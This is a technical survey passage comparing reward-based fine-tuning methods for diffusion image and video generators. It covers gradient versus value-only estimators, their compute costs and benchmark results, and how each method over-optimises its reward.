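A single model trained with DiffusionRVGE on five rewards reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on text accuracy and 23.82 on PickScore in 404 GPU-hours. DiffusionNFT's joint model has nearly the same scores (0.94, 0.91 and 23.80). Its developers did not publish the computing time, so Wang and Pang timed the official code on their own hardware and estimated at least 2,000 GPU-hours. DiffusionNFT used 40 sampling steps throughout, while DiffusionRVGE used 10 for most of its training, so the regression accounts for only part of the saving.

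### Adding the Jacobians back

The slope u applies to the finished image, so the chain rule requires multiplying it by the transposed Jacobians of the remaining steps before using it at a noisy state. Wang and Pang tried this on PickScore, rescaling each result so that only its direction changed. After 69 updates, the score was 23.18 with the Jacobians and 23.48 without them. Updates with the Jacobians also took 2.1 times as long, and with equal computing time the version without them reached 23.65.

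McAllister and colleagues saw a larger drop when they backpropagated the true reward gradient through their sampler. Alignment peaked at 68.78, well below even Flow-GRPO's 79.56.

In both experiments, the biased shortcut trained better than the direction given by the chain rule. This may be partly because Jacobians can amplify errors in the direction they multiply. Rounding error probably also contributed to Wang and Pang's result, because they computed the Jacobian products in 16-bit precision. At the noisiest step, the resulting directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.71 with those from a 32-bit calculation.

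## Measured trade-offs in bias, variance, cost and reward exploitation

In an early comparison across the families, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp, the policy-gradient method DDPO, and reward-weighted regression, an early form of reward-weighted likelihood. They trained with each method for 100 epochs on one of two rewards, then scored the resulting images for the training prompts and new ones.

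| Method | Aesthetic score, training prompts | HPSv2, training prompts | Aesthetic score, new prompts | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.73 | 2.74 | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 2.81 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 2.87 | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 3.30 | 8.71 | 3.32 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score on training prompts three times as much as reward-weighted regression did. But this version of reward-weighted regression multiplied the denoising loss by the reward itself, so an image with a score of 7 counted only 17% more than one with a score of 6. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DDPO compares with regression that uses exponential weights, or with later methods such as AWM and DiffusionNFT that also learn from bad samples.

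AlignProp's lead over DDPO was larger still. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this a 25-fold speed-up, although these times give a ratio of 29. The target was easy to reach, since 2.8 is only 0.06 above the pretrained model's score and AlignProp eventually gained 0.56.

Much of the final gap also depended on the sampler. AlignProp used a deterministic sampler, which DDPO can't use because DDPO needs noise in the sampling steps. With a noisy sampler, AlignProp's HPSv2 score fell from 3.30 to 2.97, only 0.10 above DDPO's. Value-only methods also need much less compute than they did in 2023. For example, AWM matched Flow-GRPO, which uses the same basic gradient estimate as DDPO, in a fraction of the GPU-hours.

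Human preferences matched the reward model's ranking. People preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's in 82.4% of comparisons for quality and 63.6% for matching the prompt. They preferred AlignProp's images to the pretrained model's in 79.2% of comparisons for quality and 65.6% for matching the prompt. These similar margins suggest that 100 epochs of DDPO brought little visible improvement.

### A shared loss for most methods

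Lee and colleagues compare the methods more systematically by writing most of them as one loss, which they call Reward Score Matching:

C_1(t) ( ‖s_θ − (s_ref + γ(t) g_t)‖² + C_2(t) ‖s_θ − s_old‖² ).

Here s_θ, s_ref and s_old are the scores of the current, reference and previous models, and g_t estimates ∇v_t/α, the guidance the optimal sampler needs. Each update pushes the model towards higher reward while pulling it back towards the reference and previous models. PPO, GRPO, ReFL, Adjoint Matching and SQDF all fit this form, as do DRaFT with its optional KL penalty and VGG-Flow without its correction network. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not fit exactly.

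Methods whose updates share the same form can still have different optima. If g_t were exact and γ(t) were 0.5 at every noise level, training would settle at half the guidance that the tilted target requires. Developers often choose γ(t) to compensate for an estimator's weaknesses rather than to match that target. Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly the reward gradient enters each method's update at each noise level. Typical first-order methods put most of the weight on nearly clean steps, where scoring a one-step prediction causes little bias. Policy-gradient methods such as TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard put less weight on those steps because their estimates are noisiest there.

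### Bias and variance against an exact gradient

Lee and colleagues tested the estimators on their two-dimensional problem with three clusters and a linear reward. The tilted target is another mixture of Gaussians, so the scores of the original and tilted distributions both have closed forms at every noise level. The difference between these scores is the exact guidance, and the team measured each estimator's root-mean-square error against it, using the same number of network evaluations for each estimator.

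Zeroth-order estimates from full rollouts avoided the severe bias that one-step first-order estimates had at high noise levels, but they needed many more samples. With few samples, stopping the rollout early and scoring a predicted clean sample could work better than completing it. This helped zeroth-order estimates most, because the prediction averages over possible completions, which removes the randomness of individual completions from the reward.

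In the one-dimensional example, the step that lands at t = 0.5 has variance 0.02, and the full-rollout estimate for that step had variance 116 with a baseline. Scoring the Tweedie estimate at the new state instead reduces the estimate's variance to about 8. Both estimates average to the hard value slope of 2 in this example because the Jensen gap is the same for every x_t.

In general, the shortcut adds a bias b. With K samples, its mean squared error is b² + 8/K, compared with 116/K for full rollouts. With six samples, the shortcut has the smaller error whenever b is below 4.2, which is more than twice the slope. With 1,000 samples, b must be below 0.33 for the shortcut to have the smaller error.

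The two-dimensional test measures error at a single state, so it probably favours biased estimators more than a long training run would. Over thousands of updates, noise partly cancels in the shared weights, but a consistent bias does not. The test also favours first-order estimates, because multiplying Jacobians is much easier in a small network with two inputs than in an image model.

Subtracting the average reward lowered the error of zeroth-order estimates without extra computation. Splitting the path a few times into many branches worked about as well as splitting it many times into a few, given the same amount of computation. Keeping noise in only some of the steps also helped.

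### Choosing where to spend rollouts

Lee and colleagues then adapted existing image-training methods to these findings. For the aesthetic score, they replaced TempFlow-GRPO's six continuations per step with four at the noisiest step, rising to ten at the second-to-last, and dropped the last step because its estimate was still too noisy. They also moved the factor that depends on the noise size outside the clipping, so that the same change in the model's output no longer triggers clipping sooner at late steps. The reward rose faster, with a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

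The GenEval runs used the opposite allocation, with 6, 6, 8 and 10 continuations at the first four steps and none later, because the score mostly depends on which objects appear and where. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute.

This fivefold saving is an estimate. The team took TempFlow-GRPO's learning curve from the published figure instead of rerunning the method, estimated its computing time, and excluded the time spent calculating GenEval rewards. Their version also used different clipping and time weights, so the new allocation may account for only part of the saving. Both methods scored 0.97 overall, but TempFlow-GRPO was better at giving each object the right attributes (0.91 against 0.87).

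SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary more and fewer for prompts whose images all score alike. According to the survey by Liu, He and Li, SuperFlow beat Flow-GRPO by 1.7–16.0% across several scores while using 5.4–56.3% of the training steps.

For first-order methods, Lee and colleagues replaced the gradient at a one-step prediction with ∇r(x_0), the gradient at the finished image, and applied it to earlier steps without any Jacobians. They also gave the noisy steps more weight. With both changes, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB improved the HPSv2.1 reward much faster when trained on GenEval's prompts. Changing the weights alone did not produce the same gain.

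In the one-dimensional example, VGG-Flow's exact slopes at x_t = 0 are 1.05, 0.32 and 0.14 for noise levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At the start of training, the new rule gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The original rule gave only 0.02 at noise level 0.9, nearly removing the signal. The new rule is still biased because it uses ∇r(x_0) without Jacobians, but here that bias does less harm than the original rule's damping at high noise.

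### Seven methods on a four-step generator

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods in one codebase, using generators that take only four sampling steps. Most fine-tuning methods need the velocity at a single noise level, but a few-step model predicts the average velocity over a long interval, and substituting that average works badly. Applying DiffusionNFT this way lowered the training reward from 1.450 to 1.440, while the paper's adapted version raised it to 1.509.

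Five of the methods use only reward values, which they compare within groups of images for the same prompt. These are FewStepGRPO, which adapts Flow-GRPO, and two versions each of AWM and DiffusionNFT. The "MeanFlow" versions recover the single-level velocity from extra evaluations of the generator, while the "DMD" versions train an auxiliary network to predict it.

The other two methods, ReFL and FewStepOPSD, use reward gradients. This version of ReFL differs from the original. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a finished image, predicts the clean image, and moves that prediction a fixed distance along the reward gradient. It then trains the generator to make predictions closer to the improved image. FewStepOPSD takes two shorter steps and also trains the generator to move away from an image that the method has made worse.

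Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, which are all differentiable. Each iteration used 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The table shows the results after 400 iterations on eight GPUs. Training did not use HPSv3, ImageReward, GenEval2 or text accuracy.

| Method | Seconds per iteration | Training reward | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 | Text accuracy |
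|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 1.450 | 10.30 | 1.113 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| FewStepGRPO | 423 | 1.461 | 11.58 | 1.193 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 425 | 1.477 | 12.59 | 1.265 | 0.363 | 0.413 |
| DMDAWM | 304 | 1.498 | 13.10 | 1.272 | 0.353 | 0.424 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 435 | 1.509 | 13.23 | 1.385 | 0.407 | 0.461 |
| DMDNFT | 326 | 1.519 | 13.49 | 1.343 | 0.412 | 0.448 |
| FewStepOPSD | 268 | 1.641 | 13.06 | 1.476 | 0.463 | 0.493 |
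| ReFL | 219 | 1.623 | 13.24 | 1.469 | 0.452 | 0.546 |

The two gradient methods gained more than twice as much training reward as the best value-only method, in less time. They also scored highest on ImageReward and GenEval2. Each result comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues treat GenEval2 differences below about 0.03 as too small to interpret.

The methods differ in time per iteration more because of how often they reuse each image than because of the reward gradient. The value-only methods took about 79 seconds to generate and score the images. ReFL took 175 seconds because it had to backpropagate through the reward model and the image decoder. But ReFL then trained on each image at one noise level, which took 44 seconds, whereas MeanFlowNFT trained at four, which took 355 seconds. If the update time is proportional to the number of noise levels, MeanFlowNFT with one level would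 take about 168 seconds per iteration, less than ReFL, though it might learn less from each batch.

FewStepGRPO's weak result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary samplers. Its four-step sampler adds no noise in 52% of the steps, but the method evaluates every step with the density of a different step that always adds noise. This loses the link between the sampler's own noise and the reward, and a policy gradient depends on that link.

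### Why one reward component stopped improving

All five value-only methods lowered CLIPScore, from 0.289 to between 0.279 and 0.285, even though it was part of the training reward. Both gradient methods raised it, to 0.322 and 0.317. Lin and colleagues point out that CLIPScore varies little between images for the same prompt, and that a single advantage per image mixes all three rewards. They argue that a reward gradient contains a direction from each reward.

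The more likely problem is that noise from the other two rewards hides CLIPScore's direction. Missing directions cannot be the whole explanation, because the expected policy gradient of the summed reward is the sum of the three rewards' expected policy gradients, which includes CLIPScore's direction. The ablations are consistent with the noise explanation. Training MeanFlowNFT on that reward alone raised CLIPScore to 0.308, and using 72 images per prompt instead of 24 raised it to 0.325, more than either gradient method had achieved. HPSv2 and PickScore then stopped improving.

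A reward's variance does not fully predict whether it rises either. HPSv2 rose with every method, though it accounted for only 16% of the variance of the three rewards, against 30% for CLIPScore. CLIPScore may also conflict with the changes that PickScore favours.

### A text reward without derivatives

Lin and colleagues also trained the five value-only methods on text accuracy, measured by a text-recognition program. The gradient methods could not be used with this reward. MeanFlowNFT reached an accuracy of 0.85 after 100 iterations, and both DMD methods passed that level by iteration 150. After 200 iterations, MeanFlowAWM was at 0.80 and FewStepGRPO at 0.78.

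The fast gains damaged the images. The table shows each method's first saved model with an accuracy above 0.82.

| Method | Iteration | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.498 | 5.24 | 12.86 | 1.233 | 0.363 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 100 | 0.850 | 4.99 | 10.64 | 0.887 | 0.306 |
| DMDNFT | 100 | 0.829 | 4.69 | 7.58 | 0.556 | 0.277 |
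| DMDAWM | 200 | 0.936 | 4.49 | 5.05 | 0.092 | 0.244 |

DMDAWM looks worst partly because of the cut-off. Its accuracy at iteration 100 was 0.820, just below the cut-off, so its row is for a model trained for much longer. MeanFlowNFT and DMDNFT are easier to compare because their accuracies and training lengths were similar. DMDNFT's HPSv3 score fell more than twice as much as MeanFlowNFT's.

### When the reward gradient is unreliable

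The ranking changed on video. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a four-step version of the 1.3-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.1 for 250 iterations. The reward combined two versions of HPSv3 with scores for motion quality and text alignment. No method trained on the video benchmark VBench.

| Method | GPU-hours | Training reward | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.54 | 83.68 |
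| FewStepGRPO | 1,633 | 15.89 | 83.62 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 1,637 | 16.66 | 83.70 |
| DMDAWM | 1,824 | 16.78 | 83.64 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 1,631 | 16.80 | 83.62 |
| DMDNFT | 1,824 | 17.93 | 83.38 |
| FewStepOPSD | 2,623 | 16.26 | 83.60 |
| ReFL | 2,426 | 16.46 | 83.69 |

The gradient methods used the most compute and ended with a slightly lower reward than the starting model, even though they used 1.5 times as many videos per iteration as the other methods. The lack of a usable gradient for the motion and text scores can explain little of this failure, because the two HPSv3 terms make up 96% of the total reward.

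A more likely cause is an inaccurate HPSv3 gradient. To save memory, the team decoded 21 of the 81 frames separately, without the earlier frames that the decoder normally uses. In a two-frame test, the resulting gradient pointed 79 degrees away from the one obtained by decoding the frames together (a cosine similarity of 0.19). Decoding two frames together would have needed about 126 GB of GPU memory, or an extra 189 seconds per iteration with activations moved out of GPU memory.

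Running HPSv3 in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed its score by only about 0.003 but rotated its gradient by 76 degrees on average. A reward model can thus be accurate enough to rank samples while its gradient is almost useless. The reported runs therefore used 32-bit arithmetic.

The DMD methods also lost their speed advantage. Training the auxiliary network needs backward passes, which take a lot of compute in a video model, so an iteration took 821 seconds instead of about 735.

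Lin and colleagues recommend using the reward gradient when the reward is differentiable and its gradient is practical to compute, and suggest starting with ReFL. Otherwise they favour the DiffusionNFT methods, which reached high rewards in relatively few iterations on both images and videos. They consider the auxiliary network worth using for images if its extra memory is acceptable, but warn that its larger reward gains sometimes came with larger losses elsewhere. All this advice is based on four-step models, which need unusually little compute for sampling. With a 40-step sampler, generating the images would take up a much larger share of each iteration.

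Increasing the number of sampling steps from 4 to 32 did not consistently improve results across the seven fine-tuned image models. ReFL's HPSv3 score fell from 13.80 to 12.87, while FewStepOPSD's rose from 13.06 to 13.19. Some images looked cleaner with 8 or 16 steps, so the automatic scores may not reflect all of the benefit.

### Do reward gradients make over-optimisation worse?

Unbiased first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates of the same objective have the same average, so in principle the choice between them should not change where training ends. Both lead towards the same reward flaws, but a method with a more precise gradient can reach them sooner. A fair test therefore has to separate the effect of gradient type from the effects of the KL penalty and the amount of optimisation.

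McAllister and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the gradient type. With the same sampler, FDFO did about as well on a separate prompt-matching test whether or not it used the reward model's true gradient.

The KL penalty made a much larger difference in the Flow-GRPO experiments, which used only reward values. Removing it left the GenEval score unchanged but sharply lowered image quality. Penalties can help first-order methods in the same way. On HPSv2, VGG-Flow and ReFL reached almost the same reward, but VGG-Flow, which penalises changes to the velocity, kept more diversity. The methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference in diversity.

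The amount of optimisation matters too. In the image experiment by Lin and colleagues, ReFL's HPSv3 score was 13.80 after 200 iterations and 13.24 after 400. FewStepOPSD shows the same pattern in more detail:

| Iteration | Training reward | Aesthetic score | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.570 | 6.09 | 0.405 |
| 200 | 1.606 | 6.05 | 0.441 |
| 300 | 1.624 | 5.98 | 0.486 |
| 400 | 1.641 | 5.91 | 0.493 |

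Comparing all the methods at iteration 400 therefore makes the gradient methods look more prone to over-optimisation than they are. After 100 iterations, or about 7.5 hours, FewStepOPSD had a higher training reward than any value-only method reached in 400. Its aesthetic score of 6.09 was also above their best, 6.04. At that point its text accuracy was lower than several value-only methods', but it improved with further training. The other scores indicate different starting points for over-optimisation, so a developer who watched only one of them could stop training at the wrong time.

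Methods that use only reward values, not gradients, can still over-optimise the reward badly. The text-accuracy runs lost much of their image quality, and DiffusionRVGE often replaced the requested scene with large letters. When Lin and colleagues trained MeanFlowNFT on CLIPScore alone, the aesthetic score fell by 0.64 to 0.98. On video, DMDNFT gained the most reward but had the lowest VBench score. Its videos also had the least motion of any method, even though the reward's motion score had risen.

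Kang and colleagues' experiment with SQDF supports the same conclusion. SQDF, which differentiates a learned stand-in for the reward, ended with a higher aesthetic score and much better prompt matching than PPO with a KL penalty, although its other components may explain part of this advantage.

A value-only method can also do well if it keeps a penalty. Lee and colleagues trained a GenEval model with rearranged rollouts, and its CLIPScore rose from 0.289 to 0.316 while its PickScore fell only from 22.67 to 22.28. GenEval favours simple images that an object detector can recognise, which may explain the small drop in PickScore. In their other experiments, the redesigned methods kept about as much diversity as the originals at the same reward.

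None of these experiments compares the two gradient types at the same KL divergence. Lee and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence or a similar measure of drift, but only within each gradient type. Lin and colleagues give all seven methods the same penalty weight, which does not keep the resulting models equally close to the starting model.

Reward gradients may carry a specific risk of over-optimisation. Because they show how the score changes with each coordinate, they can point to fine patterns that raise the score without visibly improving the image. Training that uses only reward values would find such patterns very slowly. The 76-degree rotation in HPSv3's gradient suggests that much of its direction reflects details that hardly affect the score. But the evidence so far links over-optimisation more closely to the reward, the penalty and the length of training than to the type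 of gradient.

### The methods side by side

The table lists what each method requires and where its errors come from. Memory refers to the generator's activations and any extra networks. A rollout can be a full sampling path, a branch of a path, or a finished image. Most training runs also average over many prompts.

| Method | Differentiable reward? | Value function? | Main source of bias | Main source of variance | Memory | Rollouts per update |
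|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation (DRaFT) | Yes | No | None before clipping | Long Jacobian products | All steps, or one at a time with checkpointing | One is enough |
| Truncated backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT-K, AlignProp) | Yes | No | Missing or underweighted early steps | Shorter Jacobian products; random cut-off | Grows with the steps kept, unless checkpointed | One is enough |
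| Shortened paths (SDO, LeapAlign, FlowBP) | Yes | No | Missing Jacobians and steps | Choice of steps; at most one Jacobian | Selected steps only | One is enough |
| Adjoint Matching | Yes | No | Lean adjoint before the optimum; discarded large targets | Jacobian products of the reference model | One step at a time | One is enough |
| Learned stand-in reward (LaSRO) | No | No, but a reward network | Wrong slope in the stand-in | Depends on how the gradient reaches the generator | Extra reward network | One, plus scored samples for the stand-in |
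| Learned value network (VARD) | No | Yes | Errors in the network; hard instead of soft value | Noise in the sampled step | Value network and one step | One, plus rollouts to train the network |
| One-image value estimate (SQDF, VGG-Flow) | Yes, or a stand-in | Approximate | No average over completions | Usually low | One or two evaluations; an extra network | One, or a stored state |
| PPO and GRPO | No | Optional baseline | Clipping, reused rollouts and reward scaling | Step noise multiplied by the whole reward | One step at a time | Usually a group per prompt |
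| Exponentially weighted likelihood | No | No | Completions from a changed model | A few samples carry most of the weight | One evaluation at a time | Many when α is small |
| AWM and DiffusionNFT | No | No | Hard instead of soft value; altered time weights | Differences between sampled images | One evaluation and copies of the weights | A group per prompt, such as 24 |
| Path-integral guidance | No | No | Finite samples in a weighted average | Unequal exponential weights | No training memory | Thousands per sampling step in the one-dimensional example |
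| FDFO and DiffusionRVGE | No | No | Missing or extra Jacobians; linear fit | Few image differences in a large space | One evaluation at a time | Two for FDFO; 24 per prompt for DiffusionRVGE |
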